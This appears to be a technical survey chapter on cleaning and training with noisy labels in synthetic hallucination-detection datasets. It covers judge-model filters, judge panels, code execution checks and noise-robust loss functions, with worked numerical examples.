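A judge model can read the whole sample and decide whether the label is right. *MedHal* used Llama-3.3-70B to assess each statement and kept those where the model's verdict matched the assigned label. For question answering, the judge was also given the correct answer. Most of the source datasets kept a majority of their samples, with the exception of the only synthetic source.

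Llama-3.3-70B had also written the samples. If it has learned a false medical claim, it may write that claim into a sample labelled faithful and then approve the sample. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for creating training data, warns that models judge their own output leniently and recommends a separate judge, usually a stronger one.

CuratorKIT's check is mainly useful for samples labelled faithful. Its judge scores how well the source supports an answer, from 0 to 1, and by default the toolkit rejects anything below 0.7. The judge uses the same passage as the generator, so it cannot err by retrieving a different one. When a sample pairs a preferred answer with a worse one, the toolkit checks only the preferred answer. In a hallucination dataset built from such pairs, this would catch missed hallucinations in the preferred answers but not failed injections in the worse ones.

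Other projects tell the judge what to look for. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of how to evaluate medical AI, the judge checks that each planted error is of the requested type, could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fits the sentence grammatically. The second check should reject harmless rewording, which a string comparison would pass. But a judge that is told about an error may look for reasons to find one, as people seemed to do when Arize showed them the council's labels. In *When Rubrics Fail*, clinicians also review the samples.

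In the planted-error test by Obeso and colleagues, Claude marked 729 of the 904 errors for checking and correctly labelled all 729 as unsupported or impossible to verify. But it also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered phrases it checked, which limits its use as a filter. If these false alarms were independent, a text in which it checked ten accurate phrases would have an 82% chance of at least one. A filter that accepted any flag as proof of a hallucination would therefore keep most failed injections in long texts. If the dataset records the edit, asking the judge about only those words is safer. Obeso and colleagues add that the test may overstate how well their method works, since facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to check than ordinary model errors.

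### Why a pass rate is not an accuracy

In *HAD*, GPT-4o planted the errors and then checked the samples for ignored instructions, misunderstood error types and wrongly marked words. It passed 82.3% of them, but the share that were valid may be different, and some of the samples that passed may still be invalid.

In the audited dataset, 900 of the 5,000 samples labelled hallucinated were failed injections. Suppose one checker rejects 80% of the failed injections, and another rejects only 40% because it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Both also reject 10% of the real hallucinations.

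| | Rejects 80% of failed injections | Rejects 40% of failed injections |
|---|---|---|
| Failed injections removed | 720 | 360 |
| Real hallucinations removed | 410 | 410 |
| Samples left | 3,870 | 4,230 |
| Pass rate | 77% | 85% |
| Wrong labels left | 180 (4.7%) | 540 (12.8%) |

The worse checker has the higher pass rate. In general, if a share *r* of the labels is wrong, and the checker rejects a share *s* of the wrong samples and *f* of the right ones, the share still wrong after filtering is

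$$r'=\frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s)+(1-r)(1-f)}$$

The builder cannot determine *s* or *f* from the pass rate alone, but can estimate both by running the checker on samples that people have already audited.

For its test set, *HAD* drew 1,240 samples, spread evenly over tasks and error types, and had two people check each one against the criteria GPT-4o had used. Of these samples, 66.37% passed. The paper doesn't make clear whether GPT-4o had already filtered them. If it had, about a third of the samples it approved failed the human check. Otherwise, GPT-4o was probably still more lenient than the human readers, although the two pass rates come from different mixtures of error types.

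A sample could fail because its error was of the wrong type, because it contained a second error, or because the two readers disagreed, so some of the third of samples that failed may still have contained a hallucination. The readers agreed on 80.56% of samples. If that figure covers the same 1,240 samples, both readers rejected about 14% and they disagreed on the other 19%.

The filter had little effect on training. *HAD* reports a macro-F1 of 76.29 for identifying error types when the detector was trained on filtered data, and 75.65 when it was trained on the same number of unfiltered samples. The 0.64-point difference could easily be due to chance.

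*HAD* also shows how a filter's prompt can favour approval. Its prompt describes the text to the judge, GPT-4o, as "a task output containing an error" and then asks whether the error meets the criteria. One criterion is that the error exists, so GPT-4o could still reject a failed injection, but it would have to contradict the prompt's description of the text.

For *Hal-Eval*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite image captions to include errors and mark where each error was. They checked a random sample by hand, and about 30% failed their criteria. They then had GPT-4 remove or repair the faulty annotations, and a second manual check found that over 97% of the cleaned data met the criteria.

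The 97% is more informative than a pass rate because people measured it. It also suggests that a model can sometimes clean its own output when given a separate prompt. However, Jiang and colleagues do not report how many samples the readers checked or whether the readers knew that GPT-4 had cleaned them. They started with about 200,000 images and ended with 130,000 annotated ones, but do not report how many of the missing 70,000 the cleaning removed. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the figures may not apply to text without images.

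### Panels of judges

Using several models as judges should reduce the effect of any one model's systematic errors. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined the verdicts of Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1 and two trained detectors, Lynx and MiniCheck-7B, based on each model's confidence. But Qwen3-32B had also written the answers and planted the errors, so it was checking its own output. The paper does not report a rejection rate.

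Adding judges to a panel can't make up for an unclear criterion. To create borderline samples, Liu and colleagues replaced exact figures with vague ones, for example changing "3,900 people" to "nearly 4,000 people". Whether that is a hallucination depends on the dataset's rules.

Judges from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a method for labelling product information in online shops, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

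$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ̄* is the average correlation between their errors. The project's panel had 21 combinations of model and prompt with an average correlation of 0.36, which makes it equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that to at most 2.8.

The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, three judges from one family count as about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families count as about 1.8. Using different families therefore helps, but the judges are still far from independent. The full panel still outperformed each of its members.

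*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a task much closer to checking for hallucinations. Nine judges from seven families decided how one sentence related to another, on three datasets with 100 human labels for each item. The panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. The paper concludes that no way of weighting the votes could fix this, because the votes did not contain the missing information.

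The voting rule also affects which examples the panel discards. Suppose three judges each reject 80% of failed injections and 10% of real hallucinations, and err independently.

| Rule | Wrong labels left | Samples discarded |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 4.7% | 23% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.3% | 18% |
| All three must approve | 0.2% | 40% |

LibreEval's council used a majority vote, while Qiu and colleagues required approval from all three of HaluCheck's models. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so the results of a real panel of this quality would fall between the single judge's figures and those for the panel's voting rule.

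### Running the code

When the sample is a program, the builder can run it instead of asking a model to read it. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) did this in *DELULU* for a benchmark of code completions, in which a model fills a gap in the middle of a file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered correct completions by inventing a method, parameter, variable or import.

In one sample, the correct line is `from PIL import Image, ImageFilter` and the altered line is `from Pillow import Image, ImageFilter`. The altered file stops with an error because programs have to import Pillow as PIL. A reader might still accept the altered line, since Pillow is a real Python package.

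Erfanian and colleagues warned that some completions labelled hallucinated might be valid code and some labelled correct might be invalid. They therefore ran the correct and altered versions of each file in an isolated environment. The correct version had to run without errors, and the altered version had to produce an error expected for its type of hallucination, such as a missing module for an invented import.

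| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Generation | About 40,000 pairs in the first round |
| Selection of difficult pairs | About 58% of the first-round pairs |
| Check that the file can run on its own | About 5% of files |
| Execution | About 40% of pairs at the first attempt, 75% after repairs to the environment |
| Expert review | 1,951 of 1,957 pairs, including 207 edited ones |

The largest cut removed files that could not run alone, whether or not their labels were correct. Most files came from large projects and needed other files from the same project.

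If all the pairs that passed execution went on to review, about 2,600 pairs entered the execution stage and 650 failed it. The paper doesn't report how many failed because the altered code worked and how many because the correct code didn't. Failed injections therefore made up at most a quarter of the pairs at this stage. The true share may be much lower, since repairs such as installing a missing library fixed more than half of the pairs that failed at first.

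The earlier selection for difficulty may have increased the share of failed injections. Four judges read each pair, and the pair was kept if at least one judge accepted the altered code or at least two rejected the correct code. When Claude had accidentally written valid code, a judge was right to accept it, but the acceptance still counted as an error. Selecting samples that judges get "wrong" therefore also selects wrong labels, and is risky without a later check such as execution.

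Three experts then reviewed the pairs. They rejected 6 and edited 207, mainly to make the altered code more plausible or to fix small faults. The edited versions had to pass execution again. The experts could see which completion was supposed to be wrong, so the 6 rejections are weak evidence of how many faults remained.

Running code gives much stronger evidence than reading it, but only for errors that stop the program. Erfanian and colleagues left out mistakes in logic, outdated functions and other faults that can occur without an error message. Even an invented parameter can fail to cause an error in Python, where many functions accept any named argument. Only 22 of the 374 Python samples are of this type.

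Code can also crash for a reason other than the requested error. The paper's example of an invented method replaces `route` with `endpoint`, but the resulting error message is about an unexpected argument to `endpoint()`, which implies that the method exists. The altered code is broken, so the label "hallucinated" is right, but "invented method" looks wrong.

Because execution had confirmed the labels, Erfanian and colleagues could use the dataset to measure how well language models judge code by reading it. Claude 4.5 Opus accepted 98.2% of the correct completions and rejected 93.8% of the altered ones. GPT-4o mini accepted 79.1% and rejected 71.6%. If used to filter the hallucinated class, Claude would have discarded about 6% of the real errors and GPT-4o mini about 28%. Both models are now out of date, and the samples were deliberately difficult. Every judge had its lowest or nearly its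 lowest score on invented imports, because detecting them requires knowing which packages exist.

### The cost of losing difficult samples

A filter discards a real hallucination when the judge misses it, which happens more often with subtle errors. Suppose half of the 4,100 real hallucinations in the audited class are obvious and half are subtle. A judge that rejects 2% of the obvious ones and 18% of the subtle ones discards 10% overall, as in the earlier example, and the subtle share falls from 50% to 46%. If the judge instead missed half of the subtle errors, their share would fall to 34%. The labels would be cleaner, but the detector would be trained on fewer subtle errors, which are the most important ones for it to learn.

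Si and colleagues added a diversity filter to FaithLens partly because their label filter can keep too many easy samples. They group similar document-claim pairs and use the most central pair from each group to form a small test set. They show the model each candidate sample as a worked example before it judges the test set. A candidate stays in the training data only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct label for at least half of the test pairs.

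The table gives the average and standard deviation of macro-F1 across the 12 test sets. A lower standard deviation means the detector performed more evenly across tasks.

| Training data | Average macro-F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All filters | 86.4 | 4.6 |
| Without the diversity filter | 85.0 | 6.4 |
| Without the label filter | 83.5 | 5.3 |
| No filters | 81.2 | 6.7 |

Removing the diversity filter lowered the average by only 1.4 points but made the results much less even. This fits the idea that label filtering alone leaves the data concentrated on certain tasks and kinds of error. Si and colleagues did not report results by difficulty, so the result doesn't show that a lack of difficult samples caused the unevenness. The diversity filter only removes samples, so it can rebalance what the label filter kept but cannot restore subtle errors that the label filter removed.

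Filtering a test set also gives an unfair advantage to the model used as the filter. If a model removes every sample where it disagrees with the label, it will score 100% on the rest as long as it repeats its verdicts. Models that make similar mistakes will benefit too. A builder who filters with a model should leave that model out of the comparison, or at least report its score separately.

People can recover some of the correctly labeled samples that the filter rejected by reading the rejects. In the example with the better checker, 410 of the 1,130 rejected samples, more than a third, are real hallucinations. These are likely to include many of the subtle errors. Any sample that a reader confirms as a hallucination can go back into the dataset with its original label.

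## Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Audits and filters leave some wrong labels in the data. A builder can limit the damage by treating doubtful samples differently or by changing how the detector learns from all samples.

### Dropping, relabelling or down-weighting a doubtful sample

The judge that checked the audited dataset found no hallucination in 1,052 of the samples labelled "hallucinated", but an estimated 335 of these do contain one. The table compares three ways to treat the 1,052 samples.

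| Treatment of the 1,052 flagged samples | Samples left | Failed injections left | Missed hallucinations left | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 10,000 | 869 | 200 | 10.7% |
| Drop them | 8,948 | 152 | 200 | 3.9% |
| Relabel them faithful | 10,000 | 152 | 535 | 6.9% |

Dropping examples leaves the fewest wrong labels, but it removes the 335 real hallucinations, which are probably subtler than average, from the training data. Relabelling keeps all the text but trains the detector not to flag those 335.

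As a compromise, the builder can down-weight each flagged sample, for example to a tenth of the normal weight, or replace its label with a probability. Since 32% of the flagged samples are real hallucinations, a label of 0.32 would be right on average.

The 2020 survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* describes label refurbishment, which mixes the assigned label with the detector's current prediction.

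If the training target is 80% label and 20% detector prediction, a sample labelled 1 that the detector scores at 0.10 gets a target of 0.82. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* groups this method with reweighting and loss correction because all three adjust an ordinary loss instead of replacing it.

Recent methods combine these options. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) has a language model relabel the samples that look wrong, then trains on them with a loss that tolerates errors, because even a strong model gets some of the new labels wrong. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) keeps every model-written label unchanged and weights it by how the classifiers' predictions for that sample have changed during training.

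### Loss correction with two flip rates

Loss correction leaves the labels alone and builds the flip rates into training. In the audited dataset, the rates were 15.8% for clean texts and 4.7% for hallucinated ones. As a matrix, with a row for each content label (clean, then hallucinated) and a column for each assigned label (faithful, then hallucinated), this is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.842&0.158\\0.047&0.953\end{pmatrix}$$

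Applying this matrix to the detector's probability *p* gives *p̃* = 0.158(1 − *p*) + 0.953*p*, the probability that the assigned label is "hallucinated".

Forward correction computes the loss from *p̃* instead of *p*. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) developed it for networks with any number of classes.

The answer "The museum closes on Christmas Day" is a failed injection labelled hallucinated. If the detector gives it a 10% chance of containing a hallucination, the ordinary loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the label, −ln 0.10, or 2.30. Forward correction first converts the 10% into the probability that the answer would be labelled hallucinated, which is 0.158 × 0.90 + 0.953 × 0.10, or 23.8%, and the loss falls to 1.44.

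The slope of the loss matters more than its size because the slope determines how far training moves the detector. The slope with respect to the detector's raw score, before conversion to a probability, falls from 0.90 to 0.30, so the wrong label moves the detector a third as far.

Among texts with a true 10% chance of containing a hallucination, 23.8% are labeled "hallucinated". Ordinary training would raise the detector's prediction for these texts to 23.8%. Forward correction converts a prediction of 10% to 23.8% before comparing it with the labels, so training leaves the prediction at 10%. Patrini and colleagues prove that the corrected loss has the same best solution as ordinary training on clean labels if the matrix is invertible and the network is flexible enough.

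For yes-or-no verdicts, raising the detector's cut-off from 50% to 55.6% is simpler and has the same effect in theory, because an uncorrected detector learns *p̃*, which is 55.6% when *p* is 50%. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that weighting the two classes differently also works. Here, a sample labelled hallucinated would count 0.8 times as much as one labelled faithful. Patrini and colleagues concede that a large network should not need loss correction in principle, but expect it to help when data is limited.

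Forward correction does not stop a network from memorising wrong labels. If the detector raised its prediction for the Christmas Day answer from 10% to 100%, its corrected loss would fall from 1.44 to 0.05. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes setting a minimum for the training loss, because noise makes some loss unavoidable. In the audited dataset, a detector that read every answer correctly would have an average corrected loss of about 0.33, so a training loss well below that would suggest memorisation.

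### The unbiased loss and its limit

Natarajan and colleagues also give a loss that is correct on average for each text. Let *ρ*<sub>0</sub> be the flip rate for clean texts and *ρ*<sub>1</sub> the rate for hallucinated ones. If *ℓ<sub>H</sub>* and *ℓ<sub>F</sub>* are the ordinary losses under the labels "hallucinated" and "faithful", the new losses are

$$\tilde\ell_H=\frac{(1-\rho_0)\ell_H-\rho_1\ell_F}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}\qquad\tilde\ell_F=\frac{(1-\rho_1)\ell_F-\rho_0\ell_H}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

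For a clean text that the detector scores at 10%, the loss is 2.43 if the label is "hallucinated" and −0.33 if it is "faithful". Since 15.8% of clean texts are labeled "hallucinated" and 84.2% are labeled "faithful", the average loss is 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

Negative losses are a practical problem. With the logarithmic loss, a network can reduce the loss on samples labelled faithful without limit by assigning an ever higher probability to their being clean.

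The formula also becomes impractical as the sum of the flip rates approaches one. With rates of 50% and 45%, the denominator is 0.05, and the same text has a loss of 22.1 under one label and −21.9 under the other. The average is still 0.11, but a detector would need an enormous number of samples to learn from losses that vary this much. If the rates sum to exactly one, the formula divides by zero, and the labels contain no information because clean and hallucinated texts are equally likely to be labeled "hallucinated".

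Patrini and colleagues extend this loss to more classes with backward correction, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of *T*. In their experiments on images and film reviews, forward correction generally worked better, which they attribute partly to it not having to invert *T*.

### Separate rates for each type of hallucination

Both corrections assume that the chance of a flip depends only on the content label. Failed injections violate this assumption because some prompts fail far more often than others.

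In the earlier example of clustered errors, 750 of the 1,000 accurate emphatic sentences were labelled hallucinated. Forward correction allows for only 15.8% being mislabelled, so the detector would still learn to give these sentences a 74% chance of containing a hallucination.

A builder who recorded the prompts can give each type its own column in the matrix. For example, the exaggeration prompt might have produced 1,500 samples, half of which failed, and the other prompts 3,500 samples, 150 of which failed.

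| Content label | Labelled faithful | Labelled exaggeration | Labelled another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (5,700 texts) | 84.2% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Hallucinated (4,300 texts) | 4.7% | 17.4% | 77.9% |

The detector still outputs one probability, *p*, but the loss now depends on the requested type. For a text labelled exaggeration, the matrix converts *p* to 0.132(1 − *p*) + 0.174*p*, which barely changes with *p*, so the label has almost no effect on the detector. The 250 sentences labelled faithful then largely determine what it learns, and its prediction for accurate emphatic sentences falls from 74% to about 3%.

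This is only a sketch, and it assumes that failures are random within each type. It also needs a larger audit. With six hallucination prompts, as in LibreEval, checking 200 samples of each type and 200 faithful ones means reading 1,400 samples. For a prompt that fails half the time, the margin of error would still be about 7 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 385 samples of that type. If one prompt causes most of the failures, dropping its samples takes less work. In the example, this would remove 750 failed injections but also 750 real exaggerations.

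### Robust losses

A robust loss limits how much any one sample can influence training, and it can be used without knowing the flip rates. The simplest is the absolute difference between the label and the predicted probability. If a text is labelled hallucinated but the model gives that label a probability of 10%, the slope of this loss with respect to the raw score (the logit) is 0.09 in magnitude, compared with 0.9 for the usual cross-entropy loss.

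This loss tolerates equal random flips because its values under the two labels always add up to one. If *e* is the share of labels flipped and *ℓ* the loss under the correct label, the expected loss is

$$(1-e)\ell+e(1-\ell)=e+(1-2e)\ell$$

Any detector that minimises *ℓ* also minimises this, as long as *e* is below one half. However, a subtle hallucination with a correct label also has little influence when the detector scores it at 10%, so difficult samples take longer to learn.

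Symmetric cross-entropy combines the ordinary loss with one that swaps the roles of label and prediction. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) used it, along with label refurbishment, in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*. They had Llama 3.1 8B assess statements and output its confidence that each was correct, then trained a small detector with those scores as labels.

Both techniques improved accuracy somewhat on HELM, a set of model-written continuations of Wikipedia articles, but only with the right settings. Accuracy fell considerably when either the swapped loss or the detector's own predictions had too much weight. The absolute loss has a good theoretical guarantee but scored 62.5%, apparently on the same data, compared with an average of 68.4% for the full method.

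### Small-loss selection and pruning

Samples with randomly flipped labels tend to have a high loss until the network memorises them, so small-loss selection trains only on the samples with lower losses. In co-teaching, two networks choose these samples for each other, so that neither simply reinforces its own mistakes. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* explains that DivideMix sorts samples into confident and unconfident groups and learns from both.

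Traces left by the generator can reverse the selection. Suppose a detector has learned that long answers are usually labelled hallucinated, so it assigns a 95% chance of hallucination to long answers and 5% to short ones.

| Answer labelled hallucinated | Is the label right? | Loss | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ashby Clock Museum first opened to the public in 1931 | No | 0.05 | Keeps it |
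| 1913 | Yes | 3.00 | Discards it |

In HaluEval's question-answering data, this would discard many of the long correct answers and short hallucinated ones, which could teach a detector not to rely on length. A second network would not help if it had learned the same pattern.

Pruning depends less on timing during training. The builder deletes the samples that confident learning flags, then trains the detector from scratch. But the classifier used to flag samples can learn generator traces too, so pruning can make the same mistake. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) reports that finding wrong labels depends heavily on how well the builder has tuned that classifier.

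### Uses in hallucination detection

Borra, Savelli and colleagues (2024) ran an early test for the same 2024 contest that Rykov and colleagues entered. In *MALTO at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, they used 500 samples with human labels, 500 rephrased copies of them and 30,000 samples labelled by SOLAR, a language model. They either weighted the three groups at 1.01, 0.4 and 0.1, or trained in stages, starting with SOLAR's labels and ending with the human ones.

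| Training | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.714 | 77.5% |
| All three groups, weighted | 0.615 | 75.3% |
| All three groups, in stages | 0.732 | 80.2% |

These results are for a model that could already recognise entailment. For a model that could not, staged training raised F1 from 0.621 to 0.708, while weighting barely changed it. Borra and colleagues describe both methods as substantial improvements, but their F1 scores support that only for staged training.

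The weight of 0.1 on each of SOLAR's 30,000 labels may have been too high, since together they still made up 81% of the total weight. Staged training ends with the human labels, but the comparison does not show how well it handles noise, because Borra and colleagues did not report training on the same mixture without stages or weights.

Zhou and colleagues tried to stop their detector from copying the mistakes of the program that labelled its training data. During training, the detector saw the correct text beside the altered one, so it could have learned to compare them word by word, as the program did. To prevent this, they randomly hid 30% of the words in the correct text for translation and 50% for summaries. For summaries, the detector performed poorly both when no words were hidden and when the correct text was removed altogether.

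They later used the detector to reduce noise in training a translation system that learned partly from its own output. Ignoring the loss on words that the detector flagged raised BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 19.3 to 20.3. Discarding whole examples with a high loss raised it to only 19.9. A dataset builder with word-level labels could likewise ignore a few doubtful words and keep the rest of the sample.

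In *HaluNet*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector with an ordinary loss on labels from a judge, then flipped some of those labels at random. Flipping 20% lowered AUC from 0.827 to 0.819, and flipping 30% lowered it to 0.791. On 284 answers with human labels, the detector trained without added flips reached an AUC of 0.874. Judge labels can therefore train a useful detector without special methods, but we can't tell from random flips how systematic errors would affect it.

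*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports almost no loss of performance with half the calibration labels flipped. At that level, yes-or-no labels contain no information, so the result suggests the detector barely uses them. The paper concludes that labels from a judge would do no meaningful harm, but a judge's mistakes are not random.

In text classification, *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes itself as the first study of learning from labels that language models generate. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still list noise-tolerant training of hallucination detectors as an open problem. None of these experiments tests a correction on failed injections.

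### When noise-handling makes things worse

Zhu and colleagues compared several methods on BERT, using film reviews with randomly flipped labels and African news headlines with rule-based labels. They gave one method the exact flip rates and co-teaching the exact share of wrong labels, information that a builder would not have. For all the methods in the table, training stopped when accuracy peaked on a validation set that also had noisy labels.

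| Method | Reviews, 20% flipped | Reviews, 40% flipped | Yorùbá headlines | Hausa headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise-handling | 92.1% | 85.9% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| Matrix with exact flip rates | 92.1% | 87.1% | 66.0% | 46.6% |
| Matrix learned in training | 92.1% | 85.9% | 61.3% | 35.4% |
| Co-teaching | 92.3% | 89.4% | 61.4% | 31.7% |
| Label smoothing | 92.1% | 87.2% | 65.4% | 46.4% |

Label smoothing trains a model to be slightly less than fully certain of each label. With 20% of labels flipped at random, no method made a noticeable difference. With 40% flipped, co-teaching gained 3.5 points, but it lost 15 on the Hausa headlines, far more than the variation between runs. Half the Hausa labels were wrong and the labelling rules were easy to learn, so co-teaching, which keeps the examples with the smallest loss, may well have kept the wrong labels.

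The exact flip rates helped most where the assumption behind them held. When Zhu and colleagues changed 45% of the labels in each news topic to one other topic, using the matrix of exact rates raised accuracy from 88.9% to 92.9%. On the Hausa headlines, even the exact rates did not improve accuracy.

When labels were flipped at random, stopping training early improved accuracy more than any of these methods did. On reviews with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 85.9% when training stopped at the peak and 65.1% without early stopping.

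Newer methods have also brought only small gains over plain BERT, a small, old model. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025), six existing methods improved on it by 0.1 to 0.8 points on two datasets with naturally occurring label errors, and the paper's own method improved on it by 1.3 points. Those datasets may have contained too few errors to leave much room for improvement.

### Choosing a method with organic text

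A builder has to try these methods and compare the results, but the wrong method can score best when the validation labels are noisy. In the example with clustered errors, the detector that wrongly flagged emphatic sentences outscored a perfect reader, so a correction that worked would appear to fail. Zhu and colleagues tuned co-teaching and the learned matrix on noisy validation labels, which may partly explain the poor results on the Hausa headlines.

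The validation set needs organic answers, preferably from the models the detector will check, labelled by people who apply the same criterion as the training data. If the text is synthetic, a detector can score well by recognising which instruction the generator was given, even after the validation labels are corrected.

A few hundred validation texts can reveal a large difference between two detectors. If the detectors disagree on 10% of texts, a set of 400 measures the gap in their accuracy to within about 3 points. That is enough to detect a failure like co-teaching's on Hausa, but confirming a gain of one point would take nearly 4,000 texts. With a smaller set, the builder has little reason to prefer a complicated method over ordinary training with early stopping unless the complicated method is clearly more accurate. The final score should come from other texts, because the best score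 among several methods is partly due to luck.
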